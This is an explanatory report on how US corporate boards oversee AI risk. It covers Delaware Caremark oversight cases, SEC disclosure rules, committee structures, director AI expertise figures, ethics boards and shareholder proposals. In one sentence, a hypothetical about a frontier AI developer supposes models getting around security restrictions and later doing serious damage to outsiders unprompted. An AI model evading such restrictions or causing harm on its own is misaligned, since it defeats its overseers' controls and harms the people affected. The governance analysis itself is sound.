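# Board committees for AI risk and AI expertise on corporate boards

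## What do the law and professional guidance ask of directors when AI is a risk?

A company's shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee the business. At a large US company, the board has around ten members, most of whom are independent, meaning that they do not work for the company and have no material business tie to it. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the strategy and the biggest decisions, and monitors risk. Management runs the company. Directors meet only several times a year and depend on the managers they oversee for most of what they know about it.

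A full board has little time, so it delegates some of its work to committees, small groups of directors, each with a written charter that defines its task. US stock exchanges require listed companies to have an audit committee of independent directors. This committee oversees the accounts and the auditors, and it tends to take on new risks that no other committee covers.

The spread of AI has led to proposals that boards write AI risk into a committee's charter and that they appoint directors with AI expertise. An AI risk committee may be a new committee or an existing one with added duties. *Recent Developments for Directors*, by Thompson, Halverstam and colleagues, reports that nearly half of Fortune 100 boards have already delegated AI oversight to a committee. In a voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six AI developers promised a committee for their safety controls.

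No general US law requires a board to form an AI risk committee or include directors with AI expertise. Directors' legal duties come largely from the decisions of Delaware judges. This is because those duties follow the law of the state where a company incorporates, and most large public companies incorporate in Delaware, wherever their offices are. The state's Court of Chancery hears disputes without a jury, and appeals go to the Delaware Supreme Court.

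### The Caremark duty

The most important rule for AI is the Caremark duty, named after a 1996 Court of Chancery decision. Directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting serious risks to them, and must act on what it shows. They can breach the duty by having no reporting system at all, or by having one and consciously ignoring its warnings, which the cases call "red flags".

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this test in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees failed to file reports of suspicious transactions. Quimbee's *Stone v. Ritter* recounts that the bank already had policies for such reports and that an employee had not followed them. The shareholders lost because the bank had a reporting system, even though it failed.

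In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), by contrast, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the dismissal of an oversight claim against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. According to Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019), the company had sold products contaminated with listeria, three people died, and a total recall brought it close to bankruptcy. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it. The directors answered that federal and state inspectors visited the plants regularly. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the court rejected this defence because a company can nominally comply with regulations while its board has no way of monitoring safety itself.

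Two years later the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, whose board had not monitored aircraft safety even after two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX. The suit settled for $237.5 million, JD Supra reports. Both courts decided only that the shareholders had alleged enough for their cases to proceed, and neither found a director liable. Boeing's directors had created an aerospace safety committee before the ruling, as part of the overhaul of safety oversight that followed the crashes, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026).

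That committee later helped them in court. In January 2024 a door plug blew out of a Boeing jet in mid-air, and shareholders sued again. Justice Morgan Zurn dismissed the case on 13 August 2026. The plaintiffs had argued that the many reports the board received on manufacturing problems were red flags. Zurn agreed with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and treated the reports as signs that the oversight system was working. Nelles, Traps and colleagues, whose firm represents Boeing, infer in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* that clear committee mandates and good records are valuable to directors. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) gives similar advice. The advice is sound on liability, but the case is weaker evidence that these measures improve safety, since the door plug blew out after the board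 had reformed its oversight.

### Bad faith and business risk

Caremark claims rarely succeed. Yehonatan Shiman, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes an $8 billion suit against Meta's directors and officers, which reached trial in July 2025, as perhaps the first Caremark claim involving a public company's director to get that far. The clearest illustration of why these claims usually fail is the SolarWinds case, *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2022).

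SolarWinds sold software for managing computer networks. In December 2020 it learned that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates. The attack affected up to 18,000 customers, and the shares lost almost 40% of their value. The shareholders' case looked strong. The company had used the password "solarwinds123" for years, and the full board had not discussed cybersecurity once in the 26 months between the company's stock market listing and the discovery of the attack. One of the two committees responsible for the subject heard a briefing in February 2019 but never held the next discussion, planned for January 2020.

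Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock still dismissed the suit. Like most Delaware companies, SolarWinds had a clause in its founding documents that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness. The plaintiffs therefore had to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting a duty. Nobody had told the board about the password, so the board could not have ignored it. The briefing was itself oversight. Glasscock called the committees' silence towards the full board "subpar" reporting, but it did not amount to having no reporting system.

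Glasscock also distinguished breaking the law from running a business risk. Blue Bell and Boeing operated under binding safety rules. SolarWinds was the victim of a crime, and the official cybersecurity guidance the plaintiffs cited did not require it to adopt any particular defence. He wrote that no Delaware court had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk, though he could imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which one might.

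The ruling sets a low standard for board committees, which is awkward for anyone who wants AI risk committees to do real work. Two functioning committees protected the other directors from liability, although neither told them anything about cybersecurity for more than two years. Glasscock did warn that a sham committee, such as one that never meets, would be no defence.

### What lawyers infer for AI

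No Delaware court had yet decided a Caremark claim over AI risk when Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, reviewed the question in May. A month later Coleman, King and Janvier (2026), in *Operational AI Washing*, likewise found no final ruling. They expect the courts to apply the existing principles unchanged, and they tell boards to prepare now:

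- name the committee responsible for AI in its charter, so that the assignment survives a change of members;
- have management map where the company uses AI;
- fix in writing which findings go from the committee to the full board;
- keep minutes that record the directors' questions and the follow-up.

Most of this follows from the cases. But the Caremark duty requires a reporting system, and a full board that regularly discusses AI has one, so Coleman and colleagues go too far when they write that a board without a designated committee has, for Caremark purposes, no one watching.

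Bongiorno and colleagues point out that AI systems often work as black boxes, which makes it hard to monitor them or to work out afterwards what went wrong. Even so, Pierluigi Matera argues on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) that the Caremark duty does not require directors to know how machine learning works internally. They may rely on experts, provided they keep checking that the reliance is reasonable. Coleman and colleagues ask for a bit more, saying that a director should notice when the company's press release doesn't match the chief technology officer's cautious assessment.

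The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* goes further, suggesting that some AI risks are so extreme that they could be the hypothetical Glasscock had in mind and so count as "mission critical", the label courts give to risks central to a business. This conflates whether a risk is mission critical with whether directors can be liable for it. Glasscock was willing to call cybersecurity mission critical for online service providers, but he doubted whether directors can be liable for a business risk when the company has broken no law. The size of the risk does not resolve that doubt.

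Shareholders have begun to sue over AI. In August 2026, an Apple shareholder brought a derivative suit (a suit on the company's behalf) against its directors and executives. The plaintiff alleges that they knowingly used copyrighted material to develop the company's AI, according to Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*. On 11 November, Alphabet shareholder Phil Rosen sued 13 of that company's directors and officers. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) describes allegations of training on pirated datasets and extracting voiceprints from recorded speech. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reports a further allegation that the board is ignoring red flags.

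These are unproven claims in California federal courts, and Apple is a California corporation, so its case may have little bearing on Delaware law. In both suits, the plaintiffs accuse the company itself of breaking the law, which is the kind of claim that has the best chance under Caremark, and neither suit depends on showing that a model is dangerous.

### A hypothetical: the board that hears nothing

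Suppose a Delaware company trains frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models. Over two years its engineers log repeated safety incidents, such as models getting around security restrictions, but no one tells the board. Then a model does serious damage to outsiders. The company pays large settlements and loses customers, and a shareholder sues the directors.

The claim belongs to the company, so the directors normally decide whether to bring it. To sue without their approval, the shareholder must first set out specific facts showing that at least half of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability.

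Plaintiffs can't claim that the board ignored warnings, because it received none. They can still claim that it had no reporting system, but that claim depends heavily on the board's records. If no committee had safety in its charter, no meeting discussed it and no procedure required management to report incidents to the board, the case resembles Blue Bell. If a committee was responsible for safety, met, and heard about it even once, the case resembles SolarWinds and probably fails.

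A plaintiff who shows that the board had no oversight system must also prove that the directors knew they were neglecting a duty. A court might infer this knowledge more readily if the company had told the public that safety was central to its work. The plaintiff must also show a connection between the neglect and the damage. If criminals misused the model, a judge may see the company as a victim, as in SolarWinds. If the model did the harm unprompted, the case would more closely resemble the one over contaminated ice cream.

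Finally, the plaintiff would want to show that the company broke a law. Breaking a voluntary pledge would probably not be enough, since official guidance was not enough in SolarWinds. Breaking a statute that requires developers to report safety incidents, like the one California enacted in 2025, would make the case much stronger.

The managers who did not tell the board about the incidents could face a greater risk of liability than the directors. Jenner & Block report that in a case about Teligent, a drug company, the court let claims proceed against the chief executive and the chief scientific officer for allegedly failing to tell the board about known regulatory problems.

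If the plaintiff did win, the damages would go to the company. Harm to outsiders would count toward the damages only to the extent that it cost the company money. The Caremark duty may make the public safer as a by-product.

### Disclosure: the cybersecurity rule as a template

Unlike lawsuits, which follow the damage, disclosure rules work earlier by making companies tell investors how they oversee a risk. Cybersecurity offers a precedent for AI. In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, adopted a rule that requires companies to report material cyber incidents promptly. Once a year, they must also describe how the board oversees cyber risk, name any committee responsible, explain how the board or committee learns of the risks, and describe management's role.

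The SEC's 2022 draft would also have made companies disclose which directors had cybersecurity expertise, but the final rule dropped this requirement. The commission said it was persuaded that managers largely design and run a company's defences, and that directors with broad experience of risk and strategy can often oversee this work without being specialists. The same reasoning would count against requiring companies to disclose directors' AI expertise.

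EY's *Cybersecurity disclosures* tracks the filings of Fortune 100 companies from 2018 on and can help show whether the rule changed anything. The 2024 figures cover the 79 companies that had filed by the end of May.

| Share of companies disclosing | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A board committee that oversees cybersecurity | 76% | 85% | 89% | 95% |
| The audit committee in that role | 61% | 67% | 72% | 81% |
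| Cybersecurity in at least one director's biography | 34% | 49% | 56% | 71% |
| Reports to the board from the chief information security officer | 9% | 16% | 28% | 70% |

Committees were nearly universal before the rule existed. Their share rose by about three points a year both before and after 2022, so the rule explains little of that increase, though there was little room left to rise. The big jump is in the last row, and it fits a rule that requires companies to explain how information reaches the board. Mentions of cybersecurity in directors' biographies also rose 15 points after 2022, even though the SEC had dropped that requirement.

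These figures measure what companies disclose. As EY cautions, a company may do things it does not disclose, and some of the practices behind the 2024 figures may be older than the rule. The series also does not show whether breaches became rarer.

An AI version of the rule is so far only a proposal. On 4 December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee voted to recommend that companies define what they mean by "artificial intelligence" and disclose how their boards oversee it, according to State of AI's *Board Fiduciary Duty in the AI Era*. The committee can only advise, so the SEC would still have to draft a rule, take comments and adopt it. In June 2026 Coleman and colleagues were still recommending the cybersecurity rule to boards as a blueprint. Based on EY's figures, investors would probably learn more from an AI rule of the same design about who briefs the board than about whether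 the briefings help.

### What the directors' association recommends

Boards also take guidance from their own profession. In 2024, the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) convened a commission on technology. Kenny and Denzel's *Technology Leadership in the Boardroom* sets out the commission's ten recommendations, which cover technology in general, with generative AI as one case among many.

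The commission recommends that the full board handle technology strategy and that standing committees oversee particular matters. Each committee should make technology a recurring duty within its own field. The audit committee, for instance, would review internal audit's assessment of the company's data governance. A dedicated technology committee is optional. The commission considers one most useful when a company faces serious disruption or is remaking itself around a technology, and says the full board should agree on the committee's scope and authority.

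It also recommends that boards reconsider which decisions must come to them. Many boards use a spending threshold, but a pilot of a new technology can fall far below it and still carry large legal or reputational risks. For AI, this may be the document's most useful advice, because a committee cannot oversee a project that management is not required to bring to it.

The commission wants every director, at a minimum, to understand technology well enough for the company's needs, just as every director should be able to read a balance sheet. It wants boards to test for this when they recruit and evaluate members. It is wary of relying on a single expert because other directors may defer to that person on matters that are the whole board's responsibility, and because a seat for technology invites demands for other specialist seats.

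The objection has merit, but each board defines proficiency for itself, and a board that knows little may set the minimum standard low. Proficiency also cannot make up for poor information. In a survey that Kenny and Denzel cited, more than a third of directors said they receive inadequate metrics for judging how technology affects the company's performance.

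## Where do companies place AI oversight, and is there evidence that it helps?

US law lets each board decide how to oversee AI. Some boards keep the responsibility with all the directors. Others assign it to an existing committee, usually the audit committee, or to a technology committee. Some companies also have an AI ethics board, which advises the company but is not a committee of its board of directors.

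### The full board, the audit committee or a technology committee

Oversight by the full board makes most sense where AI shapes the company's strategy, because strategy is every director's job. For *How Boards Can Enhance Technology Oversight to Unlock Potential*, Henderson, Smith and Edgerton reviewed filings of the large US companies in the S&P 500 and interviewed directors and executives at 18 companies. They describe an industrial company whose board dissolved its technology committee and took back the work, partly because all the directors had become interested in it. The drawbacks are that the full board has little time and no director has a particular duty to prepare for the discussion.

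An audit committee routinely questions managers about risk and already works with internal audit. But its workload is heavy, so AI may get lost among its other duties. It may also focus on the risks of AI and neglect the potential gains. Niemann, of the accounting firm EY, found that large companies describe the AI work of technology or governance committees more fully than that of audit committees, and that audit committees less often have AI in their charters. *Audit committees focusing on emerging risks like AI* (Cohn, 2026) reports that a survey by the Center for Audit Quality and Deloitte found that committee members' readiness for AI was still developing.

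A board can also split oversight among several committees. At one insurer in Henderson and colleagues' interviews, the audit and risk committee oversees technology risk, the finance committee reviews spending on digital projects, and another committee reviews technology acquisitions. This arrangement uses each committee's strengths, but it may leave no committee with a full view of a problem that spans their areas.

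A technology committee has more time for the subject. A director told Woerner, in *Digitally Savvy Boards*, that the full board spent perhaps 20% of its time on technology strategy before the company had such a committee and 40% afterwards. The committee therefore seems to have increased the full board's attention to technology instead of replacing it. But this is one director's estimate, and the committee's purpose was to find new growth. Committees set up to promote technology may be poor judges of its dangers.

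Technology committees also need to coordinate with other board committees and are hard to dissolve. One board avoided having a permanent committee by including a clause that dissolved it after it had finished overseeing several technology projects. Another board started with a three-director task force that met monthly with the chief information officer, then made it a committee after a year. Henderson and colleagues found technology committees at 13% of S&P 500 companies in 2025, up from 7% in 2018. Audit committees still oversee AI most often, but Morrison (2026), in *AI Governance*, reports a shift toward technology committees since 2023.

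Companies word their assignments of AI oversight very differently. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Wenger, 2026) compares three companies for Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. The table draws on the companies' 2025 proxy statements.

| Company | Who oversees AI | In what words | Directors presented as AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Privacy and Product Compliance Committee | "artificial intelligence development and implementation, and related risk exposures" | None; Meta did not disclose directors' skills |
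| Citigroup | Technology Committee | "policies, practices and standards related to, Generative Artificial Intelligence" | None, but directors receive training on AI |
| Lockheed Martin | Full board, with parts assigned to three committees | "primary oversight of the Company's governance of AI and related risks" | Yes, in a table of directors' skills |

Meta's wording is the broadest because it covers both developing and using AI. Meta's committee also handles content and the wellbeing of young users. Lockheed's committees have narrower tasks. For example, its audit committee discusses AI in accounting, and another committee looks at AI in classified programmes. None of the quoted duties includes a power to delay or stop a product.

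### AI ethics boards

An AI ethics board can include people a company would be unlikely to appoint as directors, such as ethicists and outside critics. But the company can usually ignore or close the board. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) discusses two ethics boards that failed.

In 2019 Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times a year and publish summaries of its discussions. Two of the appointments were controversial, and employees petitioned Google to remove both members. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned publicly in protest at how Google had set up the council. Google shut the council down a week after announcing it.

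The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, lasted three years. Its eleven members met officially twice a year and had other contact in between. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting. In June 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board, and nine members resigned. Later that year the company set up a new council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products.

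Schuett and colleagues list five choices a company makes when designing such a board: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions (including whether they bind the company), and its resources.

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) failed mainly because of who was on it. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special formation committee with enough time and expertise should often choose the first members, as happened at Meta's Oversight Board. ATEAC closed too soon to show whether its advice would have influenced Google.

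Axon's failure shows how little power its ethics board had. The company could announce a product without asking the board, and members could then only resign. A right to review products before their announcement would have let members object in private, and a binding vote might have stopped the plan. The board also had only two official meetings a year, which left little time to follow what the company was developing.

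An ethics board's power to bind the company depends largely on its legal structure. If the board is a separate legal entity, the company can agree by contract to follow its decisions, and owes damages if it doesn't. An internal panel of employees can get information more easily, but management can disband it, and its members may fear for their careers if they oppose a profitable project. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept binding decisions. The only example they found was Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company on what stays on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the board through a trust.

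Advice can still influence decisions, as when an internal committee at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures. Schuett and colleagues also propose that ethics boards review model releases, commission outside audits and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. They warn that other teams may rely on the ethics board and assess risks less thoroughly themselves. They think an ethics board would work better if it could communicate directly with a risk committee of the board of directors, which has the authority to act. On that view, an ethics board should supplement an AI risk committee rather than replace it.

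### How many companies disclose AI oversight?

Most counts rely on company filings. Niemann examined 80 of the Fortune 100, the 100 US companies with the highest revenue. Wenger used the proxy statements of the S&P 100, which are among the largest companies in the S&P 500. ISS, another firm that advises investors how to vote, covers nearly the whole US stock market in *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026). NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025) instead relies on board members' reports of what their boards had done.

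| Count | Sample | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenger | S&P 100, 2025 | Disclosed oversight by the full board or a committee | 54% |
| Niemann | 80 of the Fortune 100, 2025 | Disclosed AI duties for at least one committee | 40% |
| Henderson and colleagues | S&P 500, 2025 | Disclosed AI duties for a committee | 20% |
| ISS | 3,048 US companies, January 2026 | Disclosed board-level oversight | 8% (245 companies) |
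| NACD | 146 survey respondents, 2025 | AI duties written into committee charters | 27% |

Much of the difference comes from company size, since the largest companies disclose AI oversight far more often than the market as a whole. Definitions also differ. Wenger's figure includes oversight by full boards, and only 63% of the companies it counts, or about a third of the S&P 100, named a committee. The figures were also rising fast. Niemann's was 11% a year earlier, and Henderson and colleagues' was 6%. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026) cites a McKinsey figure of only 39% of Fortune 100 boards with any form of AI oversight, even though that figure also counts expert directors and ethics boards. It may be lower because it is based on older filings.

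Filings can understate what boards do. In NACD's survey, 62% of respondents said their boards had set aside time for the full board to discuss AI, more than twice the share that had written AI into a charter. But much of this oversight seems to have been limited. Only 6% had set up metrics for management to report on, and 6% had established a dedicated technology committee to oversee AI. The sample is small, and boards that care about governance may have been more likely to answer. A year later, NACD's *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2026) found that fewer than half of boards had reviewed how AI and related changes would affect their workforce plans.

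Companies mention AI as a risk much more readily than they explain who oversees it. According to The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026), the share of S&P 500 companies that disclose AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025. But a general warning may not cover the harm that later occurs. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved. In half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk by the time the incident began, nor did it in its next periodic filing.

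European companies disclose more than US companies. Jenkins (2026), in *Board Oversight of Cybersecurity & AI*, reports Glass Lewis figures from the 2026 season showing that about seven in ten large European companies described board oversight of AI. More than half of those in continental Europe had an AI policy, compared with about 21% of the Russell 1000, an index of roughly the 1,000 largest US companies.

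### How many directors are AI experts?

Estimates of how many directors have AI expertise differ even more. The Conference Board puts the share of S&P 500 directors with disclosed AI expertise at 2.7% in 2025, up from 1.5% in 2021. Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* (2026) uses ISS data from June 2026 and finds AI skills in about a fifth of S&P 500 non-executive directors. In that dataset, 68% of the companies have at least one such director and 24% have three or more.

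Different definitions must account for most of this gap. The Conference Board's *Board Practices and Composition* (2025) reports that most boards have 8 to 12 directors. If 2.7% of directors are AI experts, a hundred boards of 11 would have about 30 experts among their 1,100 directors. So at most about 30% of boards can have an AI expert under the Conference Board's definition, and fewer if some boards have more than one. That is far below Morgan Stanley's 68%, and six months of appointments could hardly close the gap.

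The Conference Board's announcement is also ambiguous, because one passage seems to give the figure as a share of companies. In that case, only 13 or 14 S&P 500 companies would have an AI expert on the board, and the disagreement would be even larger.

*Enhancing AI Governance*, a study by Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood for the research firm MSCI, used a stricter count and got a result close to the worked example. It used biographies to assess the AI expertise of directors at 1,120 large and medium-sized companies in developed markets. It classed 2% of the directors as AI experts, and 25% of boards had at least one by mid-2025. IBM's board, for example, includes Martha Pollack, a computer scientist and former president of Cornell University who once edited an AI research journal.

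Other companies apply a much looser standard for AI expertise. Niemann found that the AI experience in directors' biographies ranged from developing AI software to earning a certificate in AI ethics. Some 44% of the companies he studied mentioned AI among director qualifications, up from 26% in 2024, but most of those that added AI to a biography did so for someone already on the board. The 44% also includes companies that are only looking for a director with AI expertise. *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends* (Morrison, 2025) breaks the figure down into 35% that had such a director and 15% that said they were seeking one, with some companies in both groups. Morgan Stanley found that 62% of directors with AI skills had joined their boards in 2022 or earlier. Some of them may have learned a lot about AI since then, but part of the reported growth in AI expertise comes from companies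 describing the same people differently.

Smaller companies have far fewer directors with AI expertise, by any definition. ISS found a director with AI skills at 481 of its 3,048 companies, or 16%. If ISS used the same definition for the June data, about 340 of those 481 companies would be in the S&P 500, leaving about 140 among the other 2,500. This estimate is rough because the two datasets are five months apart.

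In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), 71% of about 600 directors of US public companies said their boards needed stronger AI skills. But only 27% rated specialised expertise as very important in the next board candidate, compared with 81% for fit with the board's culture.

### Does expertise pay?

Directors with AI expertise can ask harder questions and notice when a manager's answer is weak. Technology executives told Henderson and colleagues that such directors also give useful feedback on the material prepared for the board, though the executives worried that a narrow specialist would try to manage the work. Gesser, Juergens and Regner (2026), in *Board Oversight of AI*, share NACD's concern that other directors will defer to the expert, and add that those directors may stop learning about AI. Few people know AI deeply and are also qualified to be directors, and those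 few may own shares in AI companies or have ties to suppliers. Gesser and colleagues still favour appointing a good candidate, but note that boards can also draw on managers and outside advisers.

An expert also needs some influence on the board. Tufford and colleagues counted an expert as integrated only if the director was independent, sat on fewer than four boards, had a meaningful role such as a committee seat, and either owned at least $150,000 of the company's shares or was subject to a share-ownership policy. Of the 286 experts, 156 passed, and 14% of boards had an integrated expert. The most common reason for failing was not having a meaningful role. The shareholding test suits investors, who want directors to care about long-term returns. But share ownership is a doubtful sign of good oversight when the harm would fall on outsiders and caution would cost the company money.

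The main evidence that board expertise improves financial performance comes from a 2025 study by Woerner's team at MIT's Center for Information Systems Research. The team searched the biographies of 28,779 directors at 2,788 US listed companies with more than $1 billion in revenue for 162 words connected with newer technologies, including AI. They called a board "digitally and AI savvy" if at least three of its directors qualified, and about 26% of boards did. Return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' capital) at these companies averaged 10.9 percentage points above the industry average, while at the other companies it averaged 3.8 points below.

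This is a correlation. The biographies and the financial results both cover 2021 to early 2024, so the study does not show that the savvy directors arrived before the profits. Successful companies may find it easier to recruit such directors. The companies with savvy boards were also worth $15.5 billion more than their industry average, and Woerner notes that they were probably larger. Comparing companies with their own industry does not remove the effects of size.

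The measure's history is another reason for doubt. In 2019 the team used an older list of keywords, found that 24% of boards were digitally savvy, and reported that their companies did about 30% better on several measures of performance. When the team repeated the search in 2024 with the same keywords, 72% of boards qualified and the link with performance had disappeared, returning only when the team used the new list. Woerner concludes that boards have to keep up with new technology, but the same pattern would appear if successful companies were simply quicker to adopt each new technology and its vocabulary.

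Even if the effect is real, it offers little support for appointing a single AI expert. In the 2019 study, companies with one or two digitally savvy directors performed no better than those with none. One board chair recalled that two such directors had mostly talked to each other, and that digital matters came up in every discussion only after a third joined.

Academic research on related questions has similar limits. *Impact of CEO's Digital Technology Orientation and Board Characteristics on Firm Value* (Filatotchev et al., 2023) examines how investors value S&P 500 companies whose chief executives emphasise digital technology in messages to shareholders. Monitoring by independent directors strengthened the link between that emphasis and company value if the directors had digital expertise, and weakened it if they did not. The study covers digital expertise in general rather than AI expertise,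 and it measures only how investors value the company.

The finding closest to safety comes from a 2025 study by Hasija and co-authors, cited by Tufford and colleagues, which found less misconduct at companies whose lead independent director combined expertise, independence, motivation and enough time for the job. It suggests that such a director can improve a company's behaviour, but it did not test AI expertise. A direct test would compare AI incidents at similar companies before and after they appointed an AI expert or set up a committee. Public incident databases offer a starting point, although companies do not have to report to them and each database defines an incident differently.

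## What have shareholders gained by pressing boards on AI?

Investors who want a board to oversee AI better can put a shareholder proposal to a vote at the annual meeting instead of suing. So far, such proposals have won some extra disclosure but little visible change in how boards organise themselves. None of the AI proposals described below passed, and average support has fallen since 2024.

### How a proposal reaches the ballot

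A shareholder who has held a modest stake in a US company for long enough can send it a proposal. The company must print the proposal in its proxy statement unless SEC rules allow it to leave the proposal out, and the board usually adds a reply. State law gives the board the power to run the company, so proponents nearly always word their proposals as requests. A board can decline a request even if most shareholders vote for it, though directors then risk losing votes at the next board election.

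Some companies negotiate, and the shareholder who filed the proposal withdraws it in return for a concession. Others try to exclude the proposal or ask shareholders to vote against it. A company can also sue, as ExxonMobil did over a climate proposal from Arjuna Capital, an investment firm that has also filed several AI proposals. According to Sustainable Investor, the case continued even after Arjuna promised never to file such a proposal at ExxonMobil again.

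### Requests to change the board

The most direct request for an AI risk committee came from the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions. In 2024 it asked Amazon's board to create a committee of independent directors to address the human rights risks of AI. The proposal, listed in a database run by the investor network PRI, would have let the committee meet employees, customers and suppliers and hire its own experts, so its members would have relied less on management for information. The AFL-CIO argued that a dedicated committee would show shareholders which directors were responsible.

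Amazon's board opposed the request, along with 13 other shareholder proposals that year. In reply to two other requests for new committees, Amazon argued that its existing committees provided appropriate oversight. All 14 proposals failed, GeekWire reports. The AFL-CIO returned in 2025 with a milder request, for an outside assessment of how well Amazon's board and committees oversee AI's human rights risks. PRI's *Human Rights Impact of AI Deployment at AMAZON.COM, INC* puts the vote at 10.27% in favour. Amazon's founder has no shares with extra votes, so this is a fair measure of investors' views.

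In a 2024 shareholder proposal, Trillium Asset Management asked Alphabet's board to amend the charter of its existing Audit and Compliance Committee so that the committee clearly oversaw AI and made sure management followed the company's AI Principles. The charter already covered data privacy and human rights. In a statement published in the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *AI Principles and Board Oversight* (2024), Trillium argued that AI was important enough to name in the charter, and that it was unclear how the board resolved conflicts between the principles and its financial goals. The proposal won 7.40% of the vote, according to PRI.

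EdenTree, a fund manager, supported putting the duty in writing. In a comment in PRI's *Report on Generative AI Misinformation/Disinformation Risks*, it reasoned that the audit committee was already overseeing AI and that a formal assignment would make the responsibility clear to shareholders. If the committee was already doing this work, the amendment would have placed little burden on Alphabet and changed little about the oversight itself.

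In October 2025 Alphabet created a Risk and Compliance Committee. When a Canadian church pension fund proposed a similar charter amendment for 2026, the board cited the new committee as a reason to vote against it, and support fell to 3.73%. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) describes this as the only proposal on that year's ballot that could be said to have influenced the company, and says it did so before the vote. But Alphabet probably created the committee because it had agreed in 2025 to set up a board committee on risk and compliance to settle a shareholder lawsuit over antitrust. Alphabet (2026) describes the committee's focus as regulatory and operational risks, which are much broader than AI. The committee met once in 2025.

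### Requests for reports

Proposals that ask only for information have done better. In February 2024, 37.5% of votes at Apple supported a proposal for a report on how the company uses AI. The AFL-CIO had filed similar proposals at several companies, many of them in entertainment. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) lists Netflix, Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery among the media companies that faced AI proposals in 2024. It suggests that the likely reason was the 2023 strikes by actors and writers, in which AI was a central issue.

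The AFL-CIO dropped its proposals at Comcast and some others after the companies agreed to disclose more about their use of AI, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. These agreements are the campaign's clearest gains. Vote counts understate what proponents have achieved because dropped proposals never go to a vote.

Arjuna Capital's campaign concerned false information produced or spread with generative AI. Its proposal at Microsoft's December 2023 meeting won 21% of the vote, Fortune (2024) reports. Microsoft published its first Responsible AI Transparency Report the following year, though the timing alone does not show that the vote caused it. The proponents were not satisfied, and Open MIC, a non-profit that filed with Arjuna, says they submitted the proposal again in July 2024, still asking Microsoft to measure and report the risks of misinformation.

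In 2024 Arjuna and its partners asked Meta and Alphabet for an annual report on the same risks. According to the full request in Meta's proxy statement (Meta, 2024), the report was to assess the dangers to the company and to public welfare, describe the planned remedies and explain how Meta would measure whether they worked.

Meta's board called the new report unnecessary, saying that the board already oversaw these risks, directly and through its committees, and that the company published quarterly figures on its enforcement of content rules. The proponents pointed out that Meta had recently split up the team responsible for preventing harm from its AI. The board's reply addressed their request for a measure of effectiveness least, and a list of safeguards does not show how much misinformation gets past them.

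Boards also sometimes object that a report would reveal business secrets. Alphabet argued in 2026 that a proposal on immigration policy would expose sensitive strategic data. Proponents of AI reports try to answer this objection in advance. The request to Meta, for example, allowed the company to omit proprietary and legally privileged information. That protects secrets but also lets management decide what to leave out, so a company could comply with a report that gives investors little information.

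### How a majority of outside votes lost at Meta

Meta's shareholders rejected the proposal, with 16.7% in favour. But Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, controlled 61.0% of the voting power. He held about 344.5 million Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while the publicly traded Class A shares carry one. Meta's *Form 8-K* (2024) gives the vote totals for each proposal but does not separate them by share class. Subtracting Zuckerberg's votes gives an estimate of how the other shareholders voted.

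| Votes on the misinformation report, in millions | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| All shareholders | 838.8 | 4,175.4 |
| Zuckerberg's Class B shares (assumed) | 0 | 3,445.2 |
| Everyone else | 838.8 | 730.3 |

Shareholders other than Zuckerberg cast 1,569 million votes for or against the proposal, of which 838.8 million (53.5%) were in favour. This estimate assumes that Zuckerberg voted all his Class B shares against it, which is close to certain because fewer than 1.8 billion other votes were present at the meeting, far too few to explain the 4.2 billion votes against. Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) puts support at 56.3% of the independent vote, but Open MIC's timeline gives 53.6%, which fits the filing much better.

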